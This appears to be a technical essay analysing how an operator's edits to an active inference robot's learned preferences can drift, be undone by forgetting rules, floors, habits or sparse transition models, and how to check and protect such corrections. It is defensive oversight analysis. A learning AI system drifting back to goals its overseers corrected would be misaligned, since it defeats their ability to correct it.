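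Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, found a similar effect of practice in a simulated robot that navigates by sight. They moved the goal from a left exit to a right exit partway through training, and found that longer training made the robot's behaviour more habitual. The robot combines a habitual intention with a goal-directed one and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain, so a well-practised habit can outweigh a new goal. Its goal is an image chosen from its memories of the best-rewarded places, so the experiment tests whether the robot adapts to a moved reward more than whether it keeps an operator's correction.

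No published study appears to have edited learned preference counts partway through a run, left learning on and measured whether the old preference returned. Pepper would be convenient for this experiment because its world model is already frozen and its reward version has only four counts to edit. A researcher could swap the counts for neutral and goal tiles after episode 25, run the agent for another 25 episodes and compare it with an unedited agent. FrozenLake would be a demanding test because most of the lake is neutral, so the agent would add to the old preference almost every time it crossed the ice to reach the new goal.

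## Calculating whether new experience will undo the edit, and how fast

No one has yet swapped an agent's preference counts partway through a run, but the standard update rule is simple enough that we can predict much of the result. For the two-outcome robot, we need only the edited counts, the learning rate and the share of later readings that are X. The robot figures below are calculated from published rules, not measured.

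### The drift formula

Suppose the operator leaves the robot with preference counts of $x$ for outcome X and $y$ for outcome Y, with a total of $N$. Under the rule that Sajid and colleagues use in Pepper, each reading adds the learning rate, $\eta$, to the count of whatever the robot observed. After $n$ readings the total has grown by $\eta n$. If a share $f$ of those readings were X, the count for X has grown by $\eta f n$, so the preference for X is

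$$p_n = \frac{x + \eta f n}{N + \eta n}$$

At $n = 0$ this is $x/N$, the value the operator set. As $n$ grows, the edited counts make up a smaller share of both sums, and the preference approaches $f$. In the long run, the robot prefers X in proportion to how often it has been reading X, regardless of the size of any finite edit.

The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the operator's value, $p_0$, and the share $f$:

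$$p_n = w\,p_0 + (1 - w)\,f, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N + \eta n}$$

$w$ is the edit's remaining weight. It falls to a half after $N/\eta$ readings and to a tenth after $9N/\eta$, so drift is quickest just after the edit and then slows. If an edit loses a quarter of its weight in the first week, it loses the second quarter over the next two weeks and the third over the six weeks after that. An operator who extends the first week's trend in a straight line will expect the edit to fail much sooner than it does.

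To find when the preference reaches some level $c$, set $p_n = c$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{N\,(c - p_0)}{\eta\,(f - c)}$$

This applies when $c$ lies between $p_0$ and $f$. If $f$ stops short of $c$, the preference never gets there.

### Three edits with the same immediate effect

The robot's old counts are 90 for X and 10 for Y, and the learning rate is 1. Suppose that after the edit, people keep carrying it to the left station, so that 70% of its readings are X regardless of what it would have chosen.

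An operator can cut the preference for X to 0.1 by overwriting the counts for X and Y with 1 and 9, by overwriting them with 10 and 90, or by leaving X's count at 90 and adding 800 to Y's, which brings it to 810. The robot behaves identically after all three edits until it learns something.

| Edited counts (X, Y) | At once | After 20 readings | After 200 | After 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
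| 10, 90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90, 810 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

At 0.5 the robot no longer prefers the new goal to the old one. The three edits reach that point after $2N$ readings, which is 20, 200 and 1,800 readings respectively. Large counts can therefore protect an edit.

These figures are averages. Suppose each reading is an independent draw with a 70% chance of being X. Starting from counts of 1 and 9, the preference after 20 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so individual robots would cross 0.5 noticeably earlier or later. Starting from 90 and 810, the standard deviation at the crossing is under 0.01.

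The learning rate $\eta$ matters as much as the total count $N$, because the two enter the formula only as $N/\eta$. Counts of 10 and 90 with a learning rate of 0.1 drift at the same speed as counts of 100 and 900 with a learning rate of 1. An operator therefore needs both the counts and the learning rate to calculate how long the edit will last.

Small changes in $f$ also change the forecast a lot when $f$ is near the level of interest. For counts of 10 and 90, the preference reaches 0.5 after 100 readings if 90% of them are X, after 200 if 70% are, and after 800 if 55% are. If exactly half are X, the preference approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. The robot's log since the edit gives an estimate of $f$, which holds only while the robot's circumstances and behaviour stay the same.

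### When the robot's own choices supply the readings

A robot left to itself mostly observes what it seeks, so its preference helps determine $f$, which in turn determines how the preference changes next.

A model of this loop needs a rule for turning a preference into a choice. The robot described so far goes left with a probability equal to its preference for X. Many programs make an agent choose its preferred option more often by multiplying the expected free energy by a number called the precision, $\gamma$, as Smith and colleagues do in their tutorial code. With perfect beacons, the odds of going left become $(p/(1-p))^\gamma$, where $p$ is the current preference for X. At a precision of 2, a robot with a preference of 0.9 goes left about 99% of the time instead of 90%.

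Suppose also that a share $\varepsilon$ of readings are X regardless of the robot's choices, because people carry it to the left station or the old beacon reaches into the corridor. With a precision of 2, the share of readings that are X is

$$f = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The average change in the preference with each new reading is approximately

$$\frac{dp}{dn} = \frac{\eta\,(f - p)}{N + \eta n}$$

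The preference rises when the robot reads X more often than it prefers X, and falls when it reads X less often.

#### With no unavoidable exposure

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the two balance at preferences of 0, 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 is a tipping point. Below it, the robot reads X less often than its preference would suggest, so the preference keeps falling. Above it, the reverse happens.

A full edit from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore reinforces itself. At a preference of 0.1, the robot reads X only about 1.2% of the time. Starting from counts of 10 and 90, X's count levels off at 11.25 according to the equation, however long the robot runs, so the robot rarely encounters its old goal again.

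An edit that lowers the robot's preference for X from 0.9 to 0.6 does not last, because at 0.6 the robot reads X 69% of the time, which pushes the preference back up. Starting from counts of 60 and 40, the preference returns to 0.9 after about 970 readings. It then continues towards 1, so the robot ends up with a stronger preference for X than it had before the edit.

A cautious operator who reduces a preference in small steps, watching the effect of each, gives the loop time to work against the correction at every stop above the tipping point. Experience supports the edit only once the edit has made the new goal stronger than the old one.

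#### With some exposure the robot can't avoid

When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, setting $f = p$ gives a balance at $p = 1$ and two more at the solutions of

$$2p^2 - (1+\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon = 0$$

The lower solution is where a successful edit settles, and the higher one is the tipping point. They exist only when $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ is at least $8\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.17. Above that, the robot always reads X more often than it prefers X, and it eventually returns to the old goal.

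The table follows an edit to counts of 10 and 90 with a learning rate of 1.

| Unavoidable share of X | Edit settles at | Tipping point | Readings until the preference for X reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.47 | Never |
| 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.44 | Never |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 | Never |
| 0.20 | None | None | About 1.3 million |
| 0.25 | None | None | About 9,600 |
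| 0.30 | None | None | About 2,100 |
| 0.50 | None | None | About 300 |

With 10% unavoidable exposure, the preference for X after the full edit rises only from 0.10 to 0.115, which most operators would accept. With 15%, it doubles to 0.2 and stays there. A rising preference for X is therefore not enough to show that an edit is failing, since the preference may level off at a tolerable value.

An edit eventually fails if exposure is above the 0.17 threshold, but the threshold gives little indication of how soon. Just above it, failure is slow because the robot's readings and its preference nearly balance, and each reading counts for less as the total grows. At 20% exposure, the robot could wear out long before the edit fails. At 30%, the same edit fails after about 2,100 readings. A modest rise in exposure, such as from a new charging point beside the old beacon, can therefore make a safe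 edit fail within the robot's working life.

### The link to Pólya's urn

The equation above describes the average, but a real robot draws its plans at random. Pólya's urn, a classic model in probability theory, shows the effect of this randomness. An urn contains balls of two colours. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour slightly more likely next time.

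With a learning rate of 1, a precision of 1 and no unavoidable exposure, the robot's preference counts behave exactly like this urn. The chance of reading X equals X's share of the counts, and each reading of X adds one to X's count. Averaged over many runs, the preference doesn't change, but in any single run it wanders early on and then settles, because each new reading shifts the shares less as the total count grows.

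The final preference is random, and its distribution depends on the starting counts. For an urn that starts with $x$ and $y$ balls, the final share follows a beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $y$. With starting counts of 1 and 9, the final preference for X averages 0.1 but ends above 0.2 in about 13% of runs and above 0.5 in about 0.2%. Counts of 10 and 90 give the same average and about a third of the spread. With counts of 1 and 1, every final value is equally likely, which fits how early accidents set the goals of the hole-seeking agents.

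At a precision of 2, the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square of its count. One colour eventually takes over and the other stops appearing, so the urn no longer settles at an intermediate share. The average equation usually predicts the winner correctly, but chance can change the outcome when the counts are small. After the partial edit to 0.6, the new goal wins in about one run in eight if the counts are 6 and 4, but in fewer than one in a thousand if they are 60 and 40. A single successful trial of a partial edit with small counts is therefore weak evidence that the edit will work again.

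Habit counts like those in *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* can form the same loop, with plans in place of colours.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The threshold of 0.17 depends mainly on how sharply the robot chooses. At a precision of 1, no level of unavoidable exposure is safe, because even a small share of forced X readings steadily raises the preference for X and nothing offsets the rise. From counts of 10 and 90, the preference reaches 0.5 after about 1,800 readings at 20% exposure and about 36,000 at 10%. If the robot instead always takes the best-scoring plan, it reads X only when it has to for as long as it prefers Y, so the edit survives any exposure below 50%.

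An operator therefore has to find out how the program chooses plans before applying a threshold. Pepper's published algorithm takes the best-scoring plan, but its choices still vary because it samples preferences randomly. In the tutorial code by Smith and colleagues, precision starts at a set value, and the program adjusts it after new observations. The robot's precision could therefore be high enough to protect an edit in one period and too low in another.

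The calculations also assume that the robot goes left only because of its preference or because something forces it to. A robot that visits the left station to gain information will also read X there. In the model, those visits act like extra unavoidable exposure, at least until the robot has learned what it can from them. A strong habit of going left would have the same effect.

Another assumption is that every reading changes the counts. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* describes a scheme in which the agent chooses whether to update. The agent compares its model with and without the proposed addition, and the chance of accepting the addition depends on how much information it expects to gain. The worked example concerns the likelihood model. If a program applied something similar to preference counts, $n$ would have to be the number of accepted updates and $f$ the share of those that were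 X. Both could differ greatly from the figures in the sensor log.

Some programs don't score plans with the simple proportions used here. Sajid and colleagues give two summaries of the same counts: the average probability, which equals the simple proportion, and the average logarithm of the probability. The two nearly agree when counts are large. For counts of 10 and 90, the average logarithm favours Y by about 9.4 to 1, close to the 9 to 1 of the proportions. For counts of 1 and 9, it favours Y by about 15 to 1. An edit with small counts would therefore look stronger than intended at first and then weaken as readings came in, even if they arrived in the proportions the operator wanted.

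Finally, the robot has only two outcomes. If it also recorded a neutral reading in the corridor, every journey to the new goal would add to the neutral count, and the preference for the new goal would weaken even if the old one never returned. FrozenLake is this kind of environment, since most of its tiles are neutral.

### Plain decay shortens an edit's life

So far the robot has kept every count permanently. With forgetting switched on, its old counts would shrink at each update. Prakki (2024), in *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference*, gives the simplest rule:

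$$a_{t+1} = \omega\, a_t + \eta \times \text{new evidence}$$

Prakki applies this decay to the likelihood model of a simulated research agent, which has to relearn which research methods work after the environment changes. Here $\omega$ is the share of the old count kept at each update, so a setting of 0.95 removes 5% each time.

The rule shrinks the preference counts for X and Y by the same proportion. If no readings arrive, the preference stays where the operator set it, but the total count falls. After 50 updates without a reading, counts of 10 and 90 fall to about 0.8 and 6.9. The preference for X is still 0.1, but a single reading of X would now double it.

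When readings do arrive, decay limits the total. With one reading per update, a learning rate of 1 and 5% decay, the total moves towards 20 whatever counts the operator typed. If 70% of readings are X, the counts of 1 and 9 reach a preference of 0.5 after 14 updates, compared with 20 without decay. The counts of 10 and 90 reach it after 47 updates instead of 200, and the counts of 90 and 810 after 88 instead of 1,800. Increasing the total from 100 to 900 therefore makes the edit last less than twice as long with decay, compared with nine times as long without it.

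Decay also changes the feedback loop by stopping the robot's preferences from becoming steadily harder to change. The balance points stay where they were, since they depend on readings and preferences rather than on the total. At 20% unavoidable exposure and a precision of 2, the edited preference reaches 0.5 after about 220 readings, compared with 1.3 million without decay.

Decay and a smaller total make even a settled edit easier to undo. At 10% exposure, the preference settles at 0.115 and the tipping point is 0.44. With a total of 20 and 5% decay, nine readings of X in a row push the preference past the tipping point. With a total of 1,000 and no decay, it would take more than 560. One afternoon parked beside the old beacon could therefore undo the edit in the robot with decay, even if the edit had appeared stable for months.

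A designer may not want forgetting at all. *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments* (Pancham, 2021) tested it on the transition model of agents crossing a grid where a simulated wind kept changing direction. A constant forgetting rate made the agents slower to reach their goal. A memory window, which keeps only the counts from recent trials, helped when the agents could reach the goal in a single trial and otherwise made no difference. Pancham did not test preference learning, but a designer who followed these results would choose the window over a constant forgetting rate.

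Pancham's version builds the counts by adding up the experience in a window. If a program built preference counts this way, the operator would have to edit the stored trials rather than the sum, because rebuilding the counts from those trials would overwrite a change to the sum.

### Decay towards the starting values can restore the old goal

Some forgetting rules pull counts back towards the values they had at the start. *Active inference and the two-step task*, which fits learning models to people's choices, gives the rule

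$$\alpha_t = (1-\nu)\,\alpha_{t-1} + \nu\,\alpha_0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the starting count and $\nu$ is the share of the gap that closes at each update. The paper uses this rule instead of letting counts shrink towards zero, because very small counts can make the computation unstable. It applies the rule to beliefs about actions, with separate rates for actions the person has just tried and actions left untried.

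This is sensible for beliefs, because an agent that hasn't checked something recently goes back to its initial uncertainty. For preference counts it can be disastrous. Suppose the designer started the robot at 90 and 10, and the operator has changed the current counts to 10 and 90 but not the stored starting values. With 5% decay and no readings at all, the preference for X after $n$ updates is

$$p_n = 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.95^n$$

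Half the edit is gone after about 14 updates, and after 45 updates the preference is back to 0.82. Under plain decay, the preference would not have moved.

The table compares how many updates each edit takes to reach a preference of 0.5. The two middle columns assume one reading per update, with 70% of the readings being X.

| Edited counts (X, Y) | No forgetting | Plain decay, 5% | Decay towards 90 and 10, 5%, no readings |
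|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| 10, 90 | 200 | 47 | 14 |
| 90, 810 | 1,800 | 88 | 45 |

Even if the robot read only Y after the edit, with one reading per update, the old starting values would keep adding to X's count and the preference for X would still settle at 0.75. The log would show no readings of X, so an operator who looked only for exposure to X would find no explanation for why the robot came to prefer it again.

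The result depends on where the old preference came from. If the robot started with counts of 1 and 1 and learned its preference for X in service, the same rule makes the edit fade, but it pulls the robot towards indifference rather than back to its original goal. From counts of 10 and 90, the preference for X would be 0.16 after 45 updates and 0.37 after 90, and it would never pass 0.5 without new readings of X.

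*Active inference and the two-step task* also considers forgetting that depends on how surprising an outcome is. If a robot's preference counts faded this way, and its program measured surprise against those counts, the edit would make X a surprising outcome. Each reading of X would then add to the old goal's count and speed up the loss of the operator's numbers.

### Floors and the 2024 tutorial code

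A floor is the minimum value a count can have. If a program sets the floor at the starting values, it may reject part of an edit that lowers a count.

With floors of 90 for X's count and 10 for Y's, an edit to 10 and 90 becomes 90 and 90 at the next update, so the preference for X jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. An edit to 1 and 9 goes straight back to 90 and 10. An edit to 90 and 810 is unaffected because it puts neither count below its floor. But if the program also has decay, that edit gradually reverses, because X's count stays at its floor while Y's keeps shrinking. At 5% decay per update with no readings, the preference for X reaches 0.5 after 43 updates and then continues back towards 0.9.

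The August 2024 revision of the tutorial code by Smith and colleagues combines forgetting with a floor at the starting counts. This could mean that the code shrinks each count and then raises any that fell below its starting value, or that it shrinks only the gap between each count and its starting value, so that counts decay towards their starting values. The difference may not matter in ordinary use, because a count that only gains evidence never falls below its starting value under either rule.

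How fast an edited count returns to its starting value depends on the agent's forgetting rule. Suppose an operator lowers a count from its starting value of 90 to 10, then runs one update with 5% forgetting and no new evidence for that entry. If the starting value is a hard floor, the count returns to 90. If counts decay towards the starting value, it moves to 14. The operator can find out which rule the installed version uses by running this test on a copy of the agent or reading the line of code that updates the count. The lower value won't last under either rule unless the operator also changes the stored starting value.

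The simplified tutorial script has no preference counts, so neither forgetting nor the floor will undo an edit to C there. They can undo a correction to the likelihood model, the initial-state beliefs or the habits, and they would affect preferences if someone copied the rule into a program with preference counts. With the floor in place, an operator can reset a learned habit to its starting level but can't push it below that level to discourage a plan.

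Forgetting can also remove much more than 5% of the old evidence at each update. The tutorial's script for fitting the model to a person's choices starts its search for omega at 0.5, which removes half of it in either version of the code. At that rate, decay towards the starting values would raise the robot's preference for X from 0.1 to 0.5 in one update.

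## Checking whether learned world models and habits bring the old behaviour back

Suppose the operator edits C, corrects any counts behind it and then freezes it by switching off learning for C, so that the preference can no longer drift with experience. The robot may still go back to the left station, because C affects behaviour only through the scores of plans, which also depend on other arrays that the robot is still learning.

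In the *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts* by Smith and colleagues, the prior weight of a plan is proportional to

$$e^{\,\ln E - \gamma G}$$

Even with C frozen, changes in A and B can alter G, and E biases the choice of plan regardless of outcomes. An operator who finds the robot going left can print ln E and γG for each plan. If G favours the trip right but ln E outweighs it, the cause is habit. If G favours the trip left even though C favours Y, the cause is in A or B, or the robot expects to learn something on the left.

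### Routes the agent hardly knows

An agent learns its transition model from the moves it makes, and an agent that prefers X mostly makes moves that lead to X. When an operator changes the agent's goal, its model may contain very little information about how to reach the new one.

*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) measured this effect in a simulated bacterium searching for the source of a chemical. At each step, the bacterium senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing, then either "runs" one unit forward or "tumbles" to face a random new direction. Its preference for a rising concentration and its likelihood model are fixed, so it learns only B, its model of the effects of running and tumbling. The researchers compared agents that chose actions to satisfy the preference, to gain information about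 B, to do both, or at random.

Agents that pursued the preference spent most of their time running up the gradient and learned much less about other moves. The researchers then reversed the preference in a separate set of agents, which learned mostly about running down the gradient. The researchers didn't switch any agent's preference partway through, but the comparison shows that after such a switch, an agent would have had the least practice at the moves its new goal required.

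Simplifying the model could make this worse. Tschantz and colleagues tested which parameters could be removed from an agent's model without making it a poorer account of the agent's experience. In agents that pursued only the preference, these were most often the parameters for running down the gradient and for tumbling when facing up it, which an agent with the opposite preference needs. A program that prunes its transition model to save memory could therefore delete parameters that it would need after a later edit.

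The gap is easy to miss in normal use. The agents that pursued only the preference had the least accurate models overall, but they were the best at predicting the results of the actions they chose. An operator who judges B by the robot's everyday prediction errors will therefore overestimate how accurate B is, and errors on trips towards Y are a better guide.

Sometimes an agent never fills the gap. After 4,000 learning steps, 36% of the agents that pursued only the preference had models that could not guide them towards the source. The researchers counted a model as working if it brought the agent more than 50 units closer over a further 1,000 steps. Every agent in the other three groups passed, and extending the learning period to 10,000 steps didn't change the results. In one failed model that the researchers examined, the agent expected tumbling to work better than running even when it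 faced the source. It kept tumbling, so it never gathered the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap".

These agents began with random transition models, so the 36% doesn't measure how often edits fail. But an edited robot can have a similar problem. Suppose that while it was pursuing X, the robot tried the trip right four times, and a parked trolley blocked it three times. It now gives the trip a 25% chance of success and expects to read X if it fails. With the edited preferences of 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y, the trip left scores 2.30 and the trip right scores 1.75. The trip right is favoured by only 0.55 nats (the unit of these scores), compared with 2.20 if the robot expected it to succeed every time. When precision is 1, each nat of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing a plan by about 2.7, so the robot goes left 37% of the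 time instead of 10%.

The robot will still go right often enough to discover that the trolley has gone. If a failed trip could also end in something the robot strongly disliked, such as a flat battery, going right could score worse than going left, and a robot that always took the best-scoring plan would then never discover that the trolley had gone.

Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a narrow transition model might help when a new task reuses familiar moves, because the agent has fewer possibilities to search, while a fuller model might help when the task calls for unfamiliar moves. They did not test this. If they are right, moving the goal of a robot with a narrow model one room further along its usual route would be a safer edit than moving it to the opposite end of the building.

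### When curiosity helps

Many active inference agents get a bonus for plans that would teach them something about their own model, and this can draw a robot towards an unfamiliar route. Tschantz and colleagues gave one of the failed models to an agent that valued both its preference and information about its transition model, B. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, which left less and less to learn about tumbling, until running became the better choice. It then found that running kept it on a rising gradient, and after that it ran whenever it faced up the gradient, without anyone having to repair its transition model.

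The 900-step figure depends heavily on the settings. The learning rate was 0.001, so 900 steps added at most 0.9 to the agent's counts, less than one step would add at a rate of 1. The researchers also multiplied the preference term by 0.1 to keep it in the same range as the information term. Without that scaling, curiosity would have had less influence.

Smith and colleagues provide a script that shows how the bonus shrinks with experience. It uses likelihood counts for two states and two observations. For each entry with count $a$ in a column with total $N$, it calculates

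$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

and then weights these values by the states and observations that the agent expects under the plan. With small counts, the bonus is 0.505 nats. Multiplying every count by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged but cuts the bonus to 0.0505, and multiplying by ten again cuts it to 0.00505. At a precision of 1, the largest bonus multiplies the odds of choosing the plan by 1.66 and the smallest by only 1.005. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* explains the decline in the same way: the term contains the inverses of the counts, so it becomes small once the agent has had plenty of exposure.

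When there are two possible results and the agent is certain which column applies, the formula reduces to $1/(2N)$. For the robot's transition counts, this gives a bonus of 0.125 nats for going right after four attempts and 0.001 nats for going left after 500 trips. Including both bonuses lowers the share of trips that go left from 37% to 34%, a small improvement.

The bonus is much larger for a route the robot has never tried. With starting counts of 0.25 for success and 0.25 for failure, the robot gives the trip right an even chance of success and a bonus of 1 nat. It then goes left only 11% of the time, almost as rarely as if it knew the route well. If it had instead recorded 100 successes and 300 failures, its estimate would be 25% again, but the bonus would be only about 0.001 nats. Curiosity can therefore make up for a lack of experience, but it does little to correct a mistaken belief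 based on a lot of evidence.

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*. An agent that is unsure of an option's odds can learn about them by choosing it, but an agent already certain that the option pays off half the time cannot. In their simulated maze, agents that didn't know the odds favoured a risky arm over a safe one at first, because they could learn about the odds by trying it.

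Some programs offer no bonus for learning about routes, so the robot has no extra reason to try an unfamiliar one. Pancham points out that the standard scheme ignores uncertainty about transitions when it scores plans. The tutorial's example covers only the likelihood model, while Tschantz and colleagues included a term for the transition model. An operator can check for a term in G calculated from transition counts.

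### When a preferred state changes its meaning

Learning in A can make a preference over hidden states favour a different place, and a simple wiring mistake is enough to start this.

Suppose C again gives 0.1 to slot 1 (the left station) and 0.9 to slot 2 (the right). In the likelihood model, slot 1 has counts of 18 for X and 2 for Y, and slot 2 has counts of 2 for X and 18 for Y. The transition model gives "go right" a 99% chance of leading to slot 2. A technician then connects the motors the wrong way round, so "go right" takes the robot to the left station and "go left" takes it to the right.

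The robot chooses "go right" and reads X. That reading is nine times as likely in slot 1 as in slot 2, but the robot gives its transition model so much weight that it remains 92% sure it is in slot 2, so it adds 0.92 to slot 2's count for X. After 17 such trips, it expects X and Y about equally often in slot 2. The share of X implied by its preferences has risen from 18% to about 55%, although C has not changed since the operator set it. The robot keeps returning to the left station because it has learned to treat X as a normal reading in its preferred state.

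If the robot's preferences were over readings instead, the same learning would help. As the robot came to expect X from "go right", that plan would become less attractive. Its occasional "go left" trips would produce Y, so it would learn to choose that command and end up at the correct station. The slots would have swapped meanings, but the robot would be pursuing the outcome the operator wanted.

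Freezing A would not be enough to protect the preference over states if the robot took only one reading per trip, because it would still be 92% sure it was in slot 2. With A frozen and three independent readings of X on arrival, it would be 88% sure it was at the left station. It could then update its transition model to reflect that the commands had been swapped. An operator who freezes A should therefore also make sure the robot gathers enough evidence to correct its other beliefs.

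### Habits that outlast the preference behind them

Habit counts like those in *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* don't depend on whether a plan led to anything the agent now prefers. A robot that has spent years going left therefore keeps its bias towards going left when the operator edits its preferences (C).

Suppose the habit counts are 200 for the old plan and 1 for the new one, and G favours the new plan by 3 nats. That is the advantage the new plan would have if the robot preferred Y to X by 20 to 1 and both trips were reliable. At a precision of 1, the odds of choosing the old plan are

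$$\frac{200}{1} \times e^{-3} \approx 10$$

so the robot still chooses it about 91% of the time. In a program that averages log probabilities, the figure would be about 95%.

Precision multiplies G but not ln E, so doubling it to 2 would cut the old plan's share from 91% to 33%. If the program adjusts precision as it runs, a habit's influence can change even when its counts don't.

If the robot keeps learning habits, each trip adds one to the count of the plan it used. The table shows how long the new plan would take, on average, to become as likely as the old one if the old plan starts with a count of 200 and the new plan with a count of 1.

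| Advantage of the new plan | Chance of the old plan on the first trip | Trips until the two are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 99% | About 520,000 |
| 1 nat | 99% | About 3,100 |
| 2.2 nats (the robot's edit, with a reliable route) | 96% | About 130 |
| 3 nats | 91% | About 36 |
| 4 nats | 79% | About 8 |

Individual runs would vary widely, depending largely on how soon the robot first tries the new plan. Even so, a weak preference could take longer than the robot's lifetime to overcome the habit, while a strong one could do so in an afternoon. The 16 trials that Friston and colleagues ran after their late preference switch may therefore have been too few for the new preference to overcome the habit, although habits in their model work differently from the simple counts used here.

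In every row of the table, habit delays the edit's effect but doesn't reverse it. As long as G favours the new plan, the robot chooses that plan at a higher rate than the plan's share of the habit counts, so on average that share grows. Habit learning starts to work against a successful edit only if something else makes the robot go left.

A temporary obstacle could partly bring back the old behaviour without any change in C. Suppose the habit counts for left and right have both reached 200 and the robot goes left only 10% of the time. The passage to the right then closes, and the robot makes 1,000 trips left before it reopens. Even if the robot immediately recognises that the passage is clear, its habit counts are now 1,200 for left and 200 for right, so it goes left 40% of the time.

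### How fast beliefs recover when the world changes

How much habit builds up during a closure also depends on how soon the robot notices that the passage has reopened. Sajid and colleagues studied a similar problem in FrozenLake by swapping the goal and the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. They ran each agent 200 times for 500 episodes.

The active inference agent had a hidden state with two possible values, one for each arrangement of the lake. When it found the hole where it expected the goal, it inferred that the arrangement had switched. Its model already covered both arrangements, so it recovered after one episode. It scored 98.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 99.9 when nothing moved.

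The reinforcement learning agents had no such state and needed about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap. One of them, a Bayesian agent, stored its beliefs about the reward as counts, much as an active inference agent stores its model. Old evidence kept accumulating, so the agent took longer to recover after each swap. Its average fell from 99.8 on the unchanging lake to 64.4. Agents using Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state, averaged about 66 and 65.

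The experiment tested beliefs about where the goal was. Nobody edited the active inference agent's preference for a positive score, so its quick recovery is no evidence that an edit to C would last. The recovery does suggest that an edited robot could cope better with a closed passage if its model had separate states for "open" and "closed". One trip could then be enough to update its expectations, and the robot wouldn't add failures during the closure to its record of the open passage.

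This approach requires the designer to know in advance which changes to expect. Pancham decided against it for that reason and because planning with the extra states takes more computation. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their agent with simple reinforcement learners. A Bayesian learner with its own hidden state for the arrangement might have performed just as well, so the advantage may come from the model's design rather than from active inference itself.

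### What forgetting does to routes

A designer who can't list the possible changes can instead make the agent forget old transition counts. Pancham's wind experiments compared three ways of doing this. The wind changed direction every 16 trials and could push an agent sideways or stop it from moving forwards. Each agent planned four steps ahead and started with counts for an environment without wind.

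The simplest method removed 10% of the old counts after every trial. Another used the update rule of a long short-term memory cell, a neural network component with gates that control what it keeps and adds. The last kept only the experience from the latest eight trials and added back the designer's starting counts. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal in 1,024 trials with the changing wind, and the median number of steps it took when it succeeded.

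| Treatment of old counts | 3 × 3 grid: arrivals | 3 × 3 grid: steps | 4 × 4 grid: arrivals | 4 × 4 grid: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 383 | 6 | 293 | 9 |
| Remove 10% per trial | 376 | 5 | 226 | 11 |
| Memory-cell rule | 329 | 5 | 190 | 11 |
| Eight-trial window | 475 | 5 | 306 | 9.5 |

On the smaller grid, only the window made a statistically significant difference to the number of steps. Agents using it also reached the goal 24% more often than agents that kept everything. On the larger grid, the other two methods made the agents significantly slower, and the window had no clear effect.

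The main difference between the grids was whether the agent could reach the goal within one trial. On the larger grid the goal was six steps away, so a four-step trial was too short. When Pancham shortened the trials on the smaller grid to three steps, agents could not reach the goal within one trial there either, and most of the window's benefit disappeared. Agents with the window reached the goal 350 times and agents that kept everything reached it 328 times, both with a median of six steps.

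Pancham traces the failure of constant forgetting to moves the agent rarely makes. Their counts shrink almost to zero, so the next observation has far too much influence. In a strong wind, one unlucky push could lead the agent to predict that a move always fails. The memory-cell rule has a similar problem with moves for which the agent has no new experience. The window avoids this problem because the starting counts never disappear.

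A window could remove the edited robot's outdated evidence about the route to Y. Once the three failures caused by the trolley dropped out, the robot would return to its designer's assumptions about the trip right. If the designer had assumed a clear passage, the robot would be more likely to try it. But it would also forget that a passage was permanently blocked, and would have to rediscover this from time to time. Pancham's agents had to adapt to repeated changes, but an operator usually edits a goal once, so clearing the outdated counts at the time of the edit may give the same benefit without the continual forgetting.

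Constant forgetting might also do better in an agent with an information bonus for routes. If the robot's four attempts to go right lost 10% of their weight at each update, their total weight would fall to about 0.5 after 20 updates without another attempt. The bonus would rise from 0.125 nats to about 1 nat, giving the robot a strong reason to try the route again. Pancham's agents used the standard scheme, which has no such bonus, so the results don't show whether this would work.

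### Which arrays to reset, relearn or leave alone

Wiping everything the robot has learned would remove its old habits, but also its knowledge of how to reach the new goal, so different arrays need different treatment.

| Array | What to do after the edit | When to make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| E, habits | Reset the counts for the old and new plans to equal values | Leave habits unrelated to the edit alone |
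| B, transitions | Keep most of it, and let the robot relearn the routes to the new goal | Clear evidence about a route that has since changed |
| A, likelihood | Leave it alone if the readings are still accurate | Relearn it at known locations if a sensor has changed |
| D, initial state | Leave it alone | Correct it if the robot now starts somewhere else |

**Habits are the safest array to reset.** In the example with counts of 200 and 1, setting both to the same value cuts the chance of the old plan from 91% to 5%. If the program doesn't allow a reset, nine supervised trips using the new plan would raise its count to 10 and make the two plans about equally likely. The operator needs to check that the program records these trips as uses of the new plan, because it may not if someone carries the robot or drives it by remote control.

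**The transition model needs more care.** Wiping this model, B, could expose an edited robot to the same bad bootstraps as Tschantz and colleagues' agents, which started with random transition models. It is better to give the robot the experience it lacks of the route to the right. Eight successful trips to the right would raise its estimate of success there from 25% to 75% and cut the share of its trips that go left from 37% to 16%, even if its habits stayed the same. The robot has to issue the "go right" command itself, because B records the results of the robot's own actions.

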